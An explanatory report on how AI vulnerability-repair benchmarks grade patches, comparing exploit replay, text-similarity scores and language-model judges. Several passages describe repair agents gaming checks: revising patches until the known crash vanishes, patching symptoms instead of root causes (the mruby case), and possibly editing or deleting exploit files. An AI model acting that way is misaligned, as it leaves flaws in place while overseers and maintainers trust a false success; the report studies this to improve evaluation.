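# How security-repair benchmarks decide that a vulnerability patch succeeded

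## What a repair benchmark contains and how to compare two ways of scoring

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to make the program do something its owners never intended, such as leaking data or running the attacker's code. Repairing it means changing the source code so that the attack no longer works and the program still does its job. AI systems now write such repairs, and researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of real vulnerabilities, each with a procedure for deciding whether a proposed repair succeeded. Some procedures only rerun the known attack, while others also run the project's own tests, try new attacks or ask an expert. The same repair can pass one procedure and fail another, so a repair rate is hard to interpret without knowing which checks were used.

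### From a flaw to a test case

A buffer overflow is an easy vulnerability to picture. Meta (2025), which built the benchmark AutoPatchBench, illustrates it with a C function that reserves room for eight characters and then copies the user's input there with `strcpy`, a standard routine that copies the whole input regardless of its length. A longer input runs past the reserved space and overwrites adjacent memory. Often the program crashes, but an attacker who chooses the overflowing characters carefully can sometimes do much worse. The suggested repair copies at most seven characters and then adds the marker that ends a piece of text.

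Publicly reported vulnerabilities usually get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, which has a number such as CVE-2022-1276 and a short description. The US National Vulnerability Database collects these records, and *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 40,009 new ones in 2024. The records are meant to tell people who run software what to update, and they are a poor basis for a benchmark. According to *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026), such databases typically lack the input that triggers the flaw, an environment in which the old version still builds, and a verified fix.

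Fuzzing yields better material. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of partly random inputs and watches for crashes. Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to do this continuously for open-source software, and according to Mei and colleagues, it has covered more than 1,000 projects and helped to fix over 10,000 vulnerabilities. It rebuilds each project as the developers change it, reports crashes, and periodically checks whether a reported crash has gone away. Google now also attaches patches from its AI system CodeMender to eligible reports on C and C++ projects, so maintainers already face the question of when a machine-written patch is good enough.

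Crashes alone are an unreliable way to detect memory errors, since an overflow of two or three characters may damage memory without any visible sign. OSS-Fuzz therefore builds programs with sanitizers, which are checks that the compiler adds to the program. When the program makes an invalid memory access or a similar error, the sanitizer stops it and reports the type of error and the call stack, the chain of functions running at that moment. In Meta's example, `main` called `process_input`, which called `strcpy`. The call stack shows where the program failed, but the root cause, meaning the faulty code that makes the vulnerability possible, may be in another part of the program.

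The proof-of-concept input, or PoC, is the input that triggers the failure. For a C program it is often a file that the fuzzer produced; for a Python library it may be a short script that carries out the attack. Some papers use the term "proof of vulnerability" (PoV) instead. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses both terms, with "PoC" only for a complete working attack and "PoV" for a minimal trigger. This report uses "PoC" for both.

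An old PoC can be tested only if the vulnerable version of the program still builds, and old versions from OSS-Fuzz often don't. In a comparison by Mei and colleagues, 63% of the historical versions failed to build, partly because outside libraries and build tools had changed. Their collection, ARVO (Atlas of Reproducible Vulnerabilities), can rebuild and trigger 6,138 vulnerabilities from 311 C and C++ projects, 81% of those they attempted. Each vulnerability comes with its PoC and two software images, one of the vulnerable version and one of the fixed version. ARVO also identifies the change that fixed the bug, with a reported accuracy of 89.4%. Errors in this step can affect grading when a benchmark compares patches with the developers' fix. For this reason, Meta kept only 136 ARVO cases after filtering that included fuzzing the fixed versions again, and Shen, Li and colleagues (2026)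 reviewed the fixes by hand for *PATCHBENCH*.

Researchers who start from CVE records end up discarding most of them. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) began with 38,201 entries from an open vulnerability database. Only 898 had a usable sanitizer report and a working setup, and the software agents reproduced 200 of those. Wang and colleagues started with 448 Python CVEs and kept 23. A repair rate on such a benchmark describes vulnerabilities that somebody could reproduce with reasonable effort, and there is no particular reason to think these are typical of the rest.

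### What the repairing system gets and what the grader keeps

*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic task as one in which a repair tool takes a vulnerable codebase and a PoC and returns a patch. A patch lists the lines to remove from the source code and the lines to add. The grader applies the patch to the vulnerable version, rebuilds the program if the language requires it, and runs the checks.

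Some benchmarks give the model more than this minimum, and others give it less. SEC-bench supplies a description of the vulnerability along with the code and the PoC. PatchBench, from Shen and colleagues, adds the sanitizer report and the commands for building and running the program. Wang and colleagues give the model only the source files that contain the flaw, so it has to find the flaw by reading them. Wei and colleagues run their benchmark, PatchEval, once with the vulnerable function provided and once with the whole repository to search. In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), who built VulnRepairBench, provide a redacted finding. It gives the class of weakness and the suspected places in the code, but omits the CVE number, any exploit text from the public advisory and the attacks that the grader will later use.

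All of these benchmarks withhold the developers' fix from the repairing system. Lee and colleagues even removed patches that developers had posted in bug report discussions. The benchmarks differ in what else they withhold. In SEC-bench, the only attack the grader runs is the PoC that the repairing system already has, so an agent can try it before submitting and revise the patch until the crash disappears. Iranmanesh and colleagues call this oracle reuse, meaning that the same evidence is used first to guide the patch and then to certify it. The remedy is to withhold some of the evidence used for grading. A hidden test is any test used for grading that the repairing system does not see. A held-out exploit is a working attack on the same vulnerability that is available only to the grader.

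The table covers the main benchmarks, including Vul4C, which Hu, Li and colleagues assembled for their survey of 64 repair tools (*SoK*, 2025). In the last column, "existing tests" means the project's test suite before the fix, and "developer's fix tests" means the tests the maintainers added with the fix. The "reference patch" is the fix the benchmark treats as correct, usually the developers' own, sometimes cleaned up.

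| Benchmark | Paper | Source of cases | Languages | Cases | Checks on a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul4C | Hu and colleagues | Vulnerabilities of 2010–2023 in 23 software products | C/C++ | 144 | Exploit triggers and code analysis |
| SEC-bench | Lee and colleagues | CVE records | C/C++ | 200 in the paper, 300 in a later version | Program builds; PoC brings no sanitizer report |
| AutoPatchBench | Meta | ARVO | C/C++ | 136 | Program builds; PoC; ten minutes of fuzzing; comparison of program state with the reference patch |
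| VulnRepairEval | Wang and colleagues | CVE records | Python | 23 | Original exploit fails |
| PatchEval | Wei and colleagues | CVE records | Go, JavaScript, Python | 1,000, of which 230 run | PoC; unit tests; comparison with the reference patch by a language model |
| PVBench | Yu and colleagues | Issue and vulnerability trackers of 20 projects | C/C++ | 209 | PoC; existing tests; developer's fix tests |
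| PatchBench | Shen and colleagues | ARVO bugs, moved into newer versions of the projects | C/C++ | 213 | PoC and fuzzed variants of it; harmless inputs, with outputs compared to the reference patch; unit tests |
| VulnRepairBench | Iranmanesh and colleagues | Security advisories and CVE records; an earlier C/C++ collection | Java, C/C++ | 101 | Held-out exploits; regression checks; review by two people |

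The same word in the last column can refer to different checks. For PatchEval, Wei and colleagues first looked for PoCs among the tests that maintainers had committed with their fixes, accepting any that failed before the fix and passed after it. Such a test may require a particular return value or error message, which a crashing input alone cannot check. Passing "the PoC" can therefore be harder in PatchEval than in SEC-bench, and in some cases it probably amounts to passing a developer's fix test.

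### Plausible and correct patches

A plausible patch passes the automatic checks applied to it. A correct patch removes the vulnerability and preserves the program's intended behavior, whether or not a test exists to show it. Hu and colleagues similarly define a plausible patch as one that has passed security validation but may still fail to fix the vulnerability because the validation was not thorough enough.

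Meta's example of an eight-character buffer shows the difference. Suppose the PoC is a string of forty A's and there are three hypothetical patches. The first copies only the first seven characters. The second makes the function return at once, printing nothing, whenever the input is too long. The third makes it return at once only if the input consists entirely of A's. All three stop the crash, so all three are plausible under a PoC check. The third doesn't fix the vulnerability, since forty B's still overflow the buffer. The other two remove the overflow, but when the input is too long, the first prints a shortened text and the second prints nothing. Which of these the developers would want depends on the function's purpose, which a crashing input doesn't reveal, so somebody has to supply that information through a test, a specification or a judgement.

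The meaning of "plausible" therefore depends on the set of checks, which differs between papers. *ExploreRepair* (2026), which tests a repair system on PatchEval, calls a patch "plausible" if it passes the PoC test and "successful" if it also passes the unit tests. In PVBench, a patch that has passed both the PoC and the existing tests is still only plausible, because it can be rejected for failing the developer's fix tests.

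### The false discovery rate and the inflation factor

No automatic check in the table fully establishes that a patch is correct, but researchers can measure how many patches pass a looser check and then fail a stricter one.

Take an invented case. A system submits 100 patches. The loose check, say the PoC alone, accepts 80 of them, and the strict check accepts 50 of those 80. The repair rate falls from 80% to 50%, a gap of 30 percentage points. The inflation factor is the repair rate under the loose check divided by the rate under the strict one:

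80 / 50 = 1.6

The false discovery rate is the share of patches accepted by the loose check that the strict check then rejects:

(80 − 50) / 80 = 37.5%

Yu and colleagues report their results as false discovery rates, while Shen and colleagues report an inflation factor. As long as every patch that passes the strict check also passes the loose one, either number can be calculated from the other, because the false discovery rate is 1 minus 1 divided by the factor. A factor of 1.6, for example, gives a false discovery rate of 1 − 1/1.6, or 37.5%. The gap in percentage points measures how far a published repair rate would fall under the strict check. A weak system with 8 patches accepted loosely and 5 strictly out of 100 attempts has a gap of only 3 points, but its factor is still 1.6 and its false discovery rate is still 37.5%. The false discovery rate is more useful to a maintainer considering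 a single accepted patch, because it estimates the chance that the patch would fail the strict check.

The conversion fails when some patches pass the second check but not the first. Suppose 80 patches pass one check and 50 pass another, but only 40 pass both. The ratio of the two rates is still 1.6, but the false discovery rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by running the developer's fix tests only on patches that have already passed the PoC and the existing tests. The term "false discovery" also assumes that the strict check is right. If it rejects some good patches, then some of the 37.5% counted as false are actually good. If it accepts some bad ones, the true share of bad patches among the 80 could be higher.

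Both measures require that the two checks grade the same patches. Dividing a high rate from a paper with a loose check by a low rate from a paper with a strict one mixes the effect of the check with other differences between the papers. The AI system, the vulnerabilities and the information supplied may all differ, and these differences can matter more than the check. On SEC-bench, Lee and colleagues reported in 2025 that the best agent repaired 34.0% of cases. In 2026 Shen and colleagues measured 97.3% for OpenAI's Codex agent with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, on the enlarged set. The rate nearly tripled even though both papers used the same validation procedure. Benchmarks also differ in difficulty by design. PatchBench contains only bugs whose fix lies outside the functions in the crash report, which makes them harder to locate.

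### What counts as one repair

Language models produce different patches on different runs, so some researchers let a system try each vulnerability several times. Yu and colleagues ran every combination of repair tool and model five times on each of 209 vulnerabilities, for a total of 1,045 attempts per combination. Success can then be reported as a rate per attempt, which is the share of the 1,045 attempts that produced an accepted patch, or as a rate per vulnerability, which is the share of the 209 vulnerabilities with at least one accepted patch.

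Counting by attempt and counting by vulnerability can give very different results for the same patches. For example, a system might make five attempts at each of ten vulnerabilities, producing 50 patches. The loose check accepts four patches for every vulnerability, and the strict check accepts one of those four. Counted by attempt, the success rate falls from 80% under the loose check to 20% under the strict one, with an inflation factor of 4 and a false discovery rate of 75%. Counted by vulnerability, the rate is 100% under both checks and the inflation factor is 1. The rate per attempt describes the patches a user would receive. The rate per vulnerability describes what the system could achieve if somebody picked out the right patch each time, which the loose check alone cannot do. Dividing the loose rate per vulnerability (100%) by the strict rate per attempt (20%) gives a factor of 5,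 which is meaningless because it mixes the two ways of counting.

By default, Wei and colleagues allow one patch per vulnerability, so the two rates are the same for any single model in their main setting. The rates can differ when results are pooled across models. Together, the models repaired 98 of the 230 runnable cases (43%), whereas the best single model repaired 53 (23%). The higher figure counts a case as repaired if any model repaired it, which treats the whole group as one system with many attempts.

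VulnRepairBench introduces another unit, the exploit. Each case has between one and fourteen held-out exploits that the developers' fix blocks, and a patch's score is the share of these that it also blocks. If one patch blocks all fourteen exploits in its case and another fails to block the only exploit in its case, the average over the two cases is 50%, while the pooled share of blocked exploits is 14 out of 15, or 93%. Iranmanesh and colleagues publish both figures and treat the average over cases as the main result. They also score a case as zero if the system delivered no acceptable patch for it, so a system cannot raise its average by leaving out hard cases.

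## Comparing the patch's text with the developer's fix

The easiest way to grade a patch is to compare its text with the developers' fix, which doesn't require building or running the code. Researchers relied on this check when they began training language models on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, because real vulnerabilities with good tests were scarce. One early system, VRepair, learned from a large collection of ordinary bug fixes and then from a smaller one of vulnerability fixes. VulRepair (Fu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2022) replaced VRepair's basic network with a version of T5, a pretrained language model. VulMaster later added inputs including the function's syntax tree, the type of weakness and examples of similar fixes.

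### Exact match

*Rethinking the Capability of Fine-Tuned Language Models for Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Han, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) defines exact match as a score of 1 if the output matches the reference character for character, and 0 otherwise. A system's result is the share of outputs that score 1. The published figures are 16.8% for VulRepair and 20.0% for VulMaster. Han and colleagues retrained both systems and got within two percentage points of these figures, though many of the matches probably depend partly on memorised training examples.

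Most of these patches could not be run as generated. VulRepair and VulMaster output the changed code with only three tokens (the smallest units of code, such as names, numbers, operators or brackets) on either side, and these often match several places in a function. Both systems also remove line breaks, which some C code needs to compile. Han and colleagues had to retrain both systems to output more context before they could test any patches.

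Exact match rejects every correct patch whose text differs from the developers' fix. This is a particular problem when the fix uses something defined outside the function being repaired. In one case, the developers limited a value with a constant, `JPC_MAXBANDS`, from another file. VulMaster was given only the function and used 128 instead. Han and colleagues consider this a reasonable choice, but the patch scores 0. In the data used for VulRepair and VulMaster, 70% of the fixes need some outside variable or function. A model given only one function can match those fixes only by guessing or recalling the right name.

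### BLEU and CodeBLEU

BLEU gives partial credit. It dates from 2002 and comes from machine translation, where it measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one. For code the words are tokens, and the usual version looks at runs of one to four:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the patch's single tokens that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for pairs of neighbouring tokens, and so on. A token or sequence that occurs once in the reference can count only once. BP, a penalty for short output, equals 1 when the patch is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the patch's length and r is the reference's. Papers often multiply the result by 100.

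Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, argued that this ignores what is special about code, and proposed a weighted sum of four parts:

CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · BLEU_weight + γ · Match_ast + δ · Match_df

BLEU is the score described above. BLEU_weight uses only single tokens and counts the language's keywords, such as `if` and `return`, five times as heavily as other tokens. Match_ast is the share of subtrees in the reference's syntax tree that also occur in the patch's, ignoring variable and function names. A syntax tree records how statements and expressions nest. Match_df is the corresponding share for data-flow links, which show the variable each value came from. Ren and colleagues set all four weights to 0.25 in their examples, but later recommend 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 because the tree and data-flow parts tended to agree better with human ratings.

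Comparing data flow catches some errors that the other parts miss. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a function returns `x` when it should return `y`. It scores 95.47 on BLEU and 100 on the syntax tree, but its data flow differs from the reference.

BLEU scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same system. Han and colleagues found that VulMaster's evaluation code combines all outputs into one text before calculating BLEU. They instead scored each output separately and averaged the results. VulMaster's BLEU score was 29.3 in the original paper and 59.8 in their rerun, while its exact-match rate barely changed.

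### A worked example

Suppose the developers repaired a function with an eight-character buffer like this:

```c
void greet(char *s) {
    char buf[8];
    size_t n = strlen(s);
    if (n >= 8) return;
    strcpy(buf, s);
    printf("%s", buf);
}
```

A C string needs one extra byte for its end marker, so an eight-byte buffer holds at most seven characters. A hypothetical patch could match the developer's 45-token function except that its length check is `n > 8`. A string of exactly eight characters would pass this check, and its end marker would be written one byte past the buffer, so the flaw would remain.

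A second patch puts the check the other way round and drops the variable `n`:

```c
void greet(char *s) {
    char buf[8];
    if (strlen(s) < sizeof buf) {
        strcpy(buf, s);
        printf("%s", buf);
    }
}
```

This patch has 41 tokens and behaves exactly like the developers' version. Each fraction is the share of a patch's token runs that also occur in the reference.

| Patch | Single tokens | Runs of 2 | Runs of 3 | Runs of 4 | BP | BLEU × 100 |
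|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `n > 8`, still vulnerable | 44/45 | 42/44 | 40/43 | 38/42 | 1 | 94 |
| Check reversed, correct | 36/41 | 32/40 | 28/39 | 24/38 | 0.91 | 68 |

If the vulnerable function had contained the faulty check from the start, a system that changed nothing would also have scored 94. A third patch could remove the buffer and print `s` directly whenever `s` has fewer than eight characters. This makes an overflow impossible, but the patch scores 28.

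CodeBLEU makes the first result worse. Swapping `>=` for `>` doesn't change the shape of the syntax tree or where any value comes from, so the faulty patch gets full marks on the syntax and data-flow parts of the score. With equal weights, its CodeBLEU score is about 98.

The example is artificial, but real functions are usually longer, and a repair leaves most of their code unchanged, which raises every score. When Ren and colleagues tested CodeBLEU on bug fixing in Java, three systems averaged between 81 and 84 out of 100. Programmers who rated the systems' outputs from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) gave them averages between 1.4 and 2.0.

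Ren and colleagues nonetheless report a correlation of 0.979 between CodeBLEU and the human ratings on that task. The figure can be reproduced from the three systems' average scores, so it rests on three data points. It is some evidence that CodeBLEU ranks systems correctly, but little evidence that it shows whether a particular patch works. Exact match had an even higher correlation with the ratings, at 0.999. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the bugs being small and usually having only one natural fix, which the raters also had in mind.

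### Similarity scores against test results

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz*, compared CodeBLEU scores with execution results. They built CodeRover-S, an agent that receives the PoC and the sanitizer report and searches the code for the place to repair. The agent stopped the crash in slightly over half of 588 OSS-Fuzz vulnerabilities taken from ARVO. For the comparison, they selected 124 cases in which the developers had changed a single place inside one function. They told the agent to patch that function, because otherwise a low score might only mean that it had edited somewhere else.

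Of the agent's 111 patches that compiled, 86 stopped the PoC and 25 did not. The average CodeBLEU score was 0.873 for the patches that stopped it and 0.878 for those that did not. The correlation between the score and success was almost zero (−0.008).

With 111 patches, this result does not rule out a weak correlation of up to about 0.2 in either direction. Zhang and colleagues also compared whole functions, which leaves little room for scores to differ, and they counted a patch as successful if it only stopped the original PoC from working. A stricter test might have sorted the patches differently. Still, CodeBLEU did not predict whether a patch would stop one known crash, which is the least a repair has to do.

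Zhang and colleagues also ran VulMaster on the 588 vulnerabilities, after retraining it because the trained model was not public. VulMaster normally receives a function with the faulty statement already marked. They replaced the marks with the five most suspicious lines from an automatic search, and VulMaster's patches stopped the crash in only one case. Most of the patches did not compile. Much of the drop from a 20% exact-match rate must come from having to find the faulty line, a large part of the job that the text-based setup had left out, so the two results don't directly compare the two checks.

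Han and colleagues built L-AVRBench to run patches from such systems. It contains 70 vulnerable C and C++ functions from 15 projects, each with a PoC and the project's own tests. They tested VulRepair, VulMaster and VulAdvisor, a related system that gives the model written repair suggestions. Each system made 36 attempts per function, for a total of 7,560 patches, of which 131 passed both the PoC and the tests. Only four of the 131 exactly matched the developer's fix, and all four were VulRepair's patches for the same vulnerability in libtiff, an image library.

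Passing the tests doesn't prove that a patch is correct, so exact match was not necessarily wrong to reject the other 127. Han and colleagues read all 131 patches and found a reasonable one in six of the 24 combinations of system and vulnerability that had at least one passing patch. Exact match had recognised one of the six. It missed, for example, a VulMaster repair of a different libtiff vulnerability. The developers had compared a state variable with a constant that another file sets to 1, while VulMaster checked whether the variable was 0. The reviewers accepted VulMaster's patch because the variable can only be 0 or 1.

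Han and colleagues plotted BLEU and CodeBLEU scores for passing and failing patches and found that the two groups' distributions overlap heavily. They give no correlation coefficient, so the plots support the CodeRover-S result but don't make it more precise.

The ranking of the systems also changed. VulAdvisor had the highest exact-match rate in the reruns, 23.3% against VulMaster's 20.5%, but on L-AVRBench it repaired 5 vulnerabilities and VulMaster repaired 15. VulAdvisor's lead in exact matches may be weak evidence that it was the better system, because the exact-match rates come from different test sets and VulAdvisor had received correct repair suggestions in the reruns.

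### Asking a language model to compare the patches

A language model can in principle recognise that two differently written fixes do the same thing. In PatchEval, Wei and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 the candidate patch, the reference patch and information about the vulnerability, and asked each model for a verdict with reasons. They also ran tests on the 230 cases that had a working environment, because they did not trust a text comparison to show that a vulnerability was gone. The models' verdicts agreed with the test results for 76% to 81% of patches.

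Those figures are less impressive than they look. The tests accepted only 43 to 52 of each model's 230 patches, so a judge that rejected every patch would have agreed with the tests 77% to 81% of the time.

The judge wrongly accepted a patch for Grafana, a program for displaying data, because the patch built a database address safely instead of pasting strings together. But the patch called a library that the file never imported, so it did not compile. The judge also rejected working patches that looked different from the developers' fixes.

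### Why there is no inflation factor for this check

Comparing patches with the developers' fix accepts some that fail the tests and rejects some that pass, so the inflation factor does not measure how lenient the comparison is. In the worked example, any BLEU cut-off between 68 and 94 accepts the vulnerable patch and rejects the correct one. On L-AVRBench, the ratio of exact matches to patches that passed the tests is 4 to 131, or 0.03, which would make exact match look extremely strict. BLEU and CodeBLEU have no built-in cut-off, so a researcher would have to choose one to get a repair rate, and the ratio would depend on that choice.

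The PatchEval judges show how misleading the ratio can be. Gemini 2.5 accepted 47 of GPT-4.1's patches and the tests accepted 43, a ratio of 1.09 that makes the judge look only slightly lenient because its errors nearly cancelled in the total. The judge and the tests agreed on just 77% of patches, which implies that both accepted only about 19. Roughly 60% of the patches the judge accepted failed the tests, and it rejected more than half of those that passed.

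Some of PatchEval's tests may reject good patches, so the judge may not be wrong every time it disagrees with them. Even so, no standard factor can correct a repair rate based on comparison with the developer's fix, because the error depends on the system, the vulnerabilities and the number of natural ways to write each fix.

### Unrelated edits in the reference

Developers often tidy up code, add features or update documentation in the same commit that fixes a vulnerability. A repair system doesn't need to reproduce these edits, but a text comparison lowers its score for leaving them out. If the developers in the worked example had also renamed `buf` to `out`, a patch with the same check but the old name would score 82 on BLEU and 0 on exact match.

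In work by Wei and colleagues, four security researchers went through the fixes for 1,000 vulnerabilities by hand and kept only the lines needed to remove each flaw. Eight senior experts then reviewed the results and revised 103 of them, because the first group had separated the edits wrongly or the fix itself was unsuitable. This makes the comparison fairer, but a correct patch that takes a different approach still won't match the developer's fix.

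### What the comparison is still good for

The main reason to keep the check is the effort it takes to reproduce vulnerabilities. Wei and colleagues allowed two hours per vulnerability to get a PoC working, and 770 of their 1,000 cases still had only a cleaned-up fix and nothing to run. A benchmark must either compare patches with that fix or include only the cases that were easy to reproduce. Wei and colleagues treat execution as the standard and suggest a language-model judge where a rough answer is enough. Given how often their judges accepted failing patches, such a judge seems too lenient for deciding whether to merge a particular patch.

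Exact match is useful despite its low rates, but only for accepting patches. A patch identical to a correct fix doesn't need to be run, while one that differs may still be correct and needs another check. A benchmark could therefore accept exact matches immediately and run only the rest, although on L-AVRBench this would have avoided running only four of 7,560 patches.

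## Running the reported exploit again

Running the patched program can show whether the known attack still works, which comparing patches cannot. Most repair benchmarks include this check, and SEC-bench relies on it alone. Lee and colleagues apply the patch, compile the program with the sanitizer switched on, rerun the original proof-of-concept exploit, and accept the patch if the sanitizer report no longer appears.

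A grader still needs a rule for when the reported error counts as fixed. Suppose the PoC overflows a buffer in one function, and a patch shortens the copy there. If the next function then reads past the end of the shortened text, the PoC causes a new error instead of the original one. Shen and colleagues reject a patch if the input still causes any sanitizer error, which seems safer. However, this rule could reject a good patch if the same input also reached a second, unrelated flaw, so the grader should first confirm that the PoC runs cleanly with the reference patch. Lee and colleagues ran this test on their own reference patches and found 17 cases that needed correcting.

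The grader also can't require the program to finish successfully, because the right response to a malformed file is often to reject it with an error message. Lee and colleagues told the software agents preparing the reference patches to aim for exit code 0, the usual signal of success, but allowed exit code 1 if the message indicated ordinary error handling.

### Broken builds and timeouts

If a patch breaks the build, a grading script that checks only for a sanitizer report could record a success, because a program that never runs cannot crash. The same can happen if the patched program loops until the time limit, or if the harness, the small program that feeds it the input, is missing.

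Iranmanesh and colleagues avoid this by giving each run one of three outcomes. "Reproduced" means that the exploit ran and had its harmful effect, and "blocked" means that it ran without that effect. Everything else, including timeouts, failed builds and missing harnesses, is "inconclusive" and earns no credit.

How the grader counts inconclusive runs can change the repair rate. If 50 of 100 patches block the exploit, 30 don't, and 20 are inconclusive because they break the build, the repair rate is 50% when the grader counts inconclusive runs as failures and 62.5% when it excludes them.

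| Treatment of the 20 broken builds | Repair rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as blocked | 70% |
| Leave them out | 50/80 = 62.5% |
| Count them as failures | 50% |

Here 50% is the right answer, since nobody can use a program that doesn't build. If the grader's own server had failed instead, repeating or excluding the runs would be fairer. Iranmanesh and colleagues exclude inconclusive runs when they score held-out exploits. This rule alone would reward broken builds, but they score only patches that have already built and passed other checks, and a case without such a patch gets zero.

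The grader must also confirm that the exploit works in its own environment. Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore begin a repair only after an exploit succeeds against the vulnerable version. For one flaw in libtiff, their system failed to produce a working exploit in three attempts, so it never attempted a patch. They also restore the exploit files if the patching agent edits or deletes them, because those changes could stop the exploit without fixing the vulnerability.

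A successful run on the old version doesn't show that the patched version works. To test that, the grader needs a harmless input that the program should still handle normally.

### Exploits that work only some of the time

Some exploits depend on thread timing or on where the program places data in memory, so they can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Lee and colleagues describe sanitizer verdicts as deterministic, which is reasonable for the sanitizer itself, since it reports any error it can detect whenever that error occurs. But the error may not occur on every run, and their grading procedure has no rule for repeating the PoC.

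The number of repeats needed is easy to estimate. If the exploit succeeds against the vulnerable program with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, a patch that changes nothing survives k runs with probability

(1 − p)^k

If an exploit triggers the vulnerability on only half of its runs, a useless patch will pass a single run half the time and five runs in a row about 3% of the time. If the exploit works on only 20% of runs, it takes 14 runs to bring the chance of accepting a useless patch below 5%. A grader should therefore measure how often the exploit works on the vulnerable version before choosing how many times to run it on the patched one.

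A patch may make the exploit less reliable without removing the flaw. If a small change in timing lowers the exploit's chance of succeeding on each run from 0.5 to 0.1, the patch passes all five runs 59% of the time. More runs make a false pass less likely, but no fixed number rules it out.

Flaky exploits are especially misleading when a benchmark counts a vulnerability as repaired if any of several patches passes. If the exploit triggers only half the time on unrepaired code, and five useless patches are each tested once, the chance that at least one passes is 97%.

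Lee and colleagues repeated one experiment five times, using SWE-agent with the model o3-mini. The repair rate averaged 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 7.9. That spread comes mainly from the agent writing different patches each time, so it doesn't measure how reliable the exploits are.

### Replaying a full attack

Sanitizers work well for memory errors in C and C++, but many flaws never cause a crash. A web application may run normally while letting an attacker read someone else's files. To test a repair of such a flaw, the grader needs an exploit with a visible harmful effect.

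Wang and colleagues built VulnRepairEval around exploits of this kind. For each of its 23 Python vulnerabilities, they assembled an attack from public material and checked that it had the expected result. The grader runs the attack in two isolated containers, one with the original program and one with the patched program. It compares the output, error messages and exit code from each run with those expected from a successful attack. A repair counts as successful if the patch can be applied and the attack succeeds against the original program but fails against the patched one.

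Wang and colleagues argue that a full attack is better evidence than a minimal trigger, because a repair is meant to stop attacks. This is convincing for the unpatched program, where a successful attack proves that the flaw matters. It is less clear for the patched program, because a full attack usually has several steps, and a patch can disrupt any of them without fixing the flaw. If an exploit uploads a file and then gets the server to run it, a patch that merely renames the upload field will make the exploit fail. A minimal trigger is less prone to this problem because it has fewer irrelevant steps.

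Python adds another difficulty because it has no separate compilation step to catch broken code. A patch with a syntax error may apply cleanly but prevent the program from loading, so the attack fails and the patch could meet both conditions for success. But Wang and colleagues list syntax errors among the reasons for failed repairs, so they may have caught such patches another way.

Twelve models each tried to repair 23 vulnerabilities, and 20 of the 276 attempts succeeded (7%). Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with five repairs, followed by DeepSeek R1 with four. Four models repaired nothing. The 20 successes cover eight vulnerabilities, so no model repaired the other 15.

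How the grader applied patches also affected these numbers. A patch identifies the place to edit by line numbers and neighbouring lines, and language models often get these slightly wrong. The grader first tried a strict tool and, if that failed, a more tolerant one that searches nearby for matching lines. Eight of the 20 successful patches needed the tolerant tool. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have had four repairs and DeepSeek R1 two.

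The models had to find the flaw themselves, and most failures came from looking in the wrong place, so the low success rates don't show that the check is strict. DeepSeek V3 found no vulnerability in 20 of the 23 cases, but all three patches it produced passed. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported a vulnerability in every case and repaired two. The benchmark therefore measures the ability to find a flaw at least as much as the ability to fix it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

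### SEC-bench a year later

In the original SEC-bench experiments, many patches failed before the grader could run the PoC. For the agent framework OpenHands, 62% of failures were patches in an invalid format. In one case, OpenHands changed about 7,000 lines, while the two other agents changed fewer than ten. Some patches from other agents didn't compile. Lee and colleagues limited spending to $1.00 or $1.50 per task, depending on the model, for the two more capable agents.

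Shen and colleagues allowed up to $5 per task in the 2026 rerun. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol reached 97.3%, failing eight of 300 tasks, so the benchmark can hardly distinguish it from a better agent.

In 81% of its patches, the agent edited a function on the crash stack, which is the call stack in the sanitizer's report. The developers' fixes also touched the stack in 208 of the 300 tasks, or 69%, and were entirely off it in the other 92.

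The 92 tasks are more informative. Even there, 64% of the agent's patches (about 59) edited a function on the crash stack. Shen and colleagues infer that agents often skip the search for the root cause, and they are probably right. But the figure only describes where the edits were made. Some of these patches may also have corrected the cause elsewhere, and others may have adequately stopped the flaw from a different place. PoC replay accepts all of them, so it can't distinguish the good patches from the bad.

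The instructions may also have encouraged this behavior. Lee and colleagues tell the agent to make minimal changes so that the program no longer fails at the reported crash points, and to keep revising until the crash is gone. They also tell it to analyze the root cause and avoid side effects, but the grader checks neither. Shen and colleagues kept the same instructions for the rerun.

### A patch in the wrong part of mruby

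One SEC-bench case, CVE-2022-1276, shows how a patch can stop the crash but leave the flaw in place. The flaw is in mruby, a small interpreter for the Ruby programming language. mruby compiles a program into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that a virtual machine then executes.

The compiler and the virtual machine have to use the same convention for passing arguments to a method. If there are 14 or fewer, the compiler puts each argument in its own register, a numbered storage slot. If there are 15 or more, it packs them into an array and puts the array in a single register. The virtual machine uses the number of arguments to determine how to read them.

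The flaw appears in assignments of roughly this form, where `s` is a string:

```ruby
s[a1, a2, ..., a13, key: k] = x
```

The 13 ordinary arguments, the keyword argument and the assigned value `x` total 15, so the compiler should pack them. It correctly lowers its limit for ordinary arguments to 13 when a keyword argument is present, but a later condition uses the fixed number 14 instead. Since 13 is below 14, the compiler leaves the arguments unpacked.

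The virtual machine then counts 15 arguments, so it treats an ordinary value in the register as the address of an array and reads memory it should not. The sanitizer stops the program at this point, so the crash report points to the virtual machine and not to the compiler, whose part in the failure came earlier.

The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The agent instead made the virtual machine check that the value is an array before reading it. The PoC no longer crashes the program, and the patch passes.

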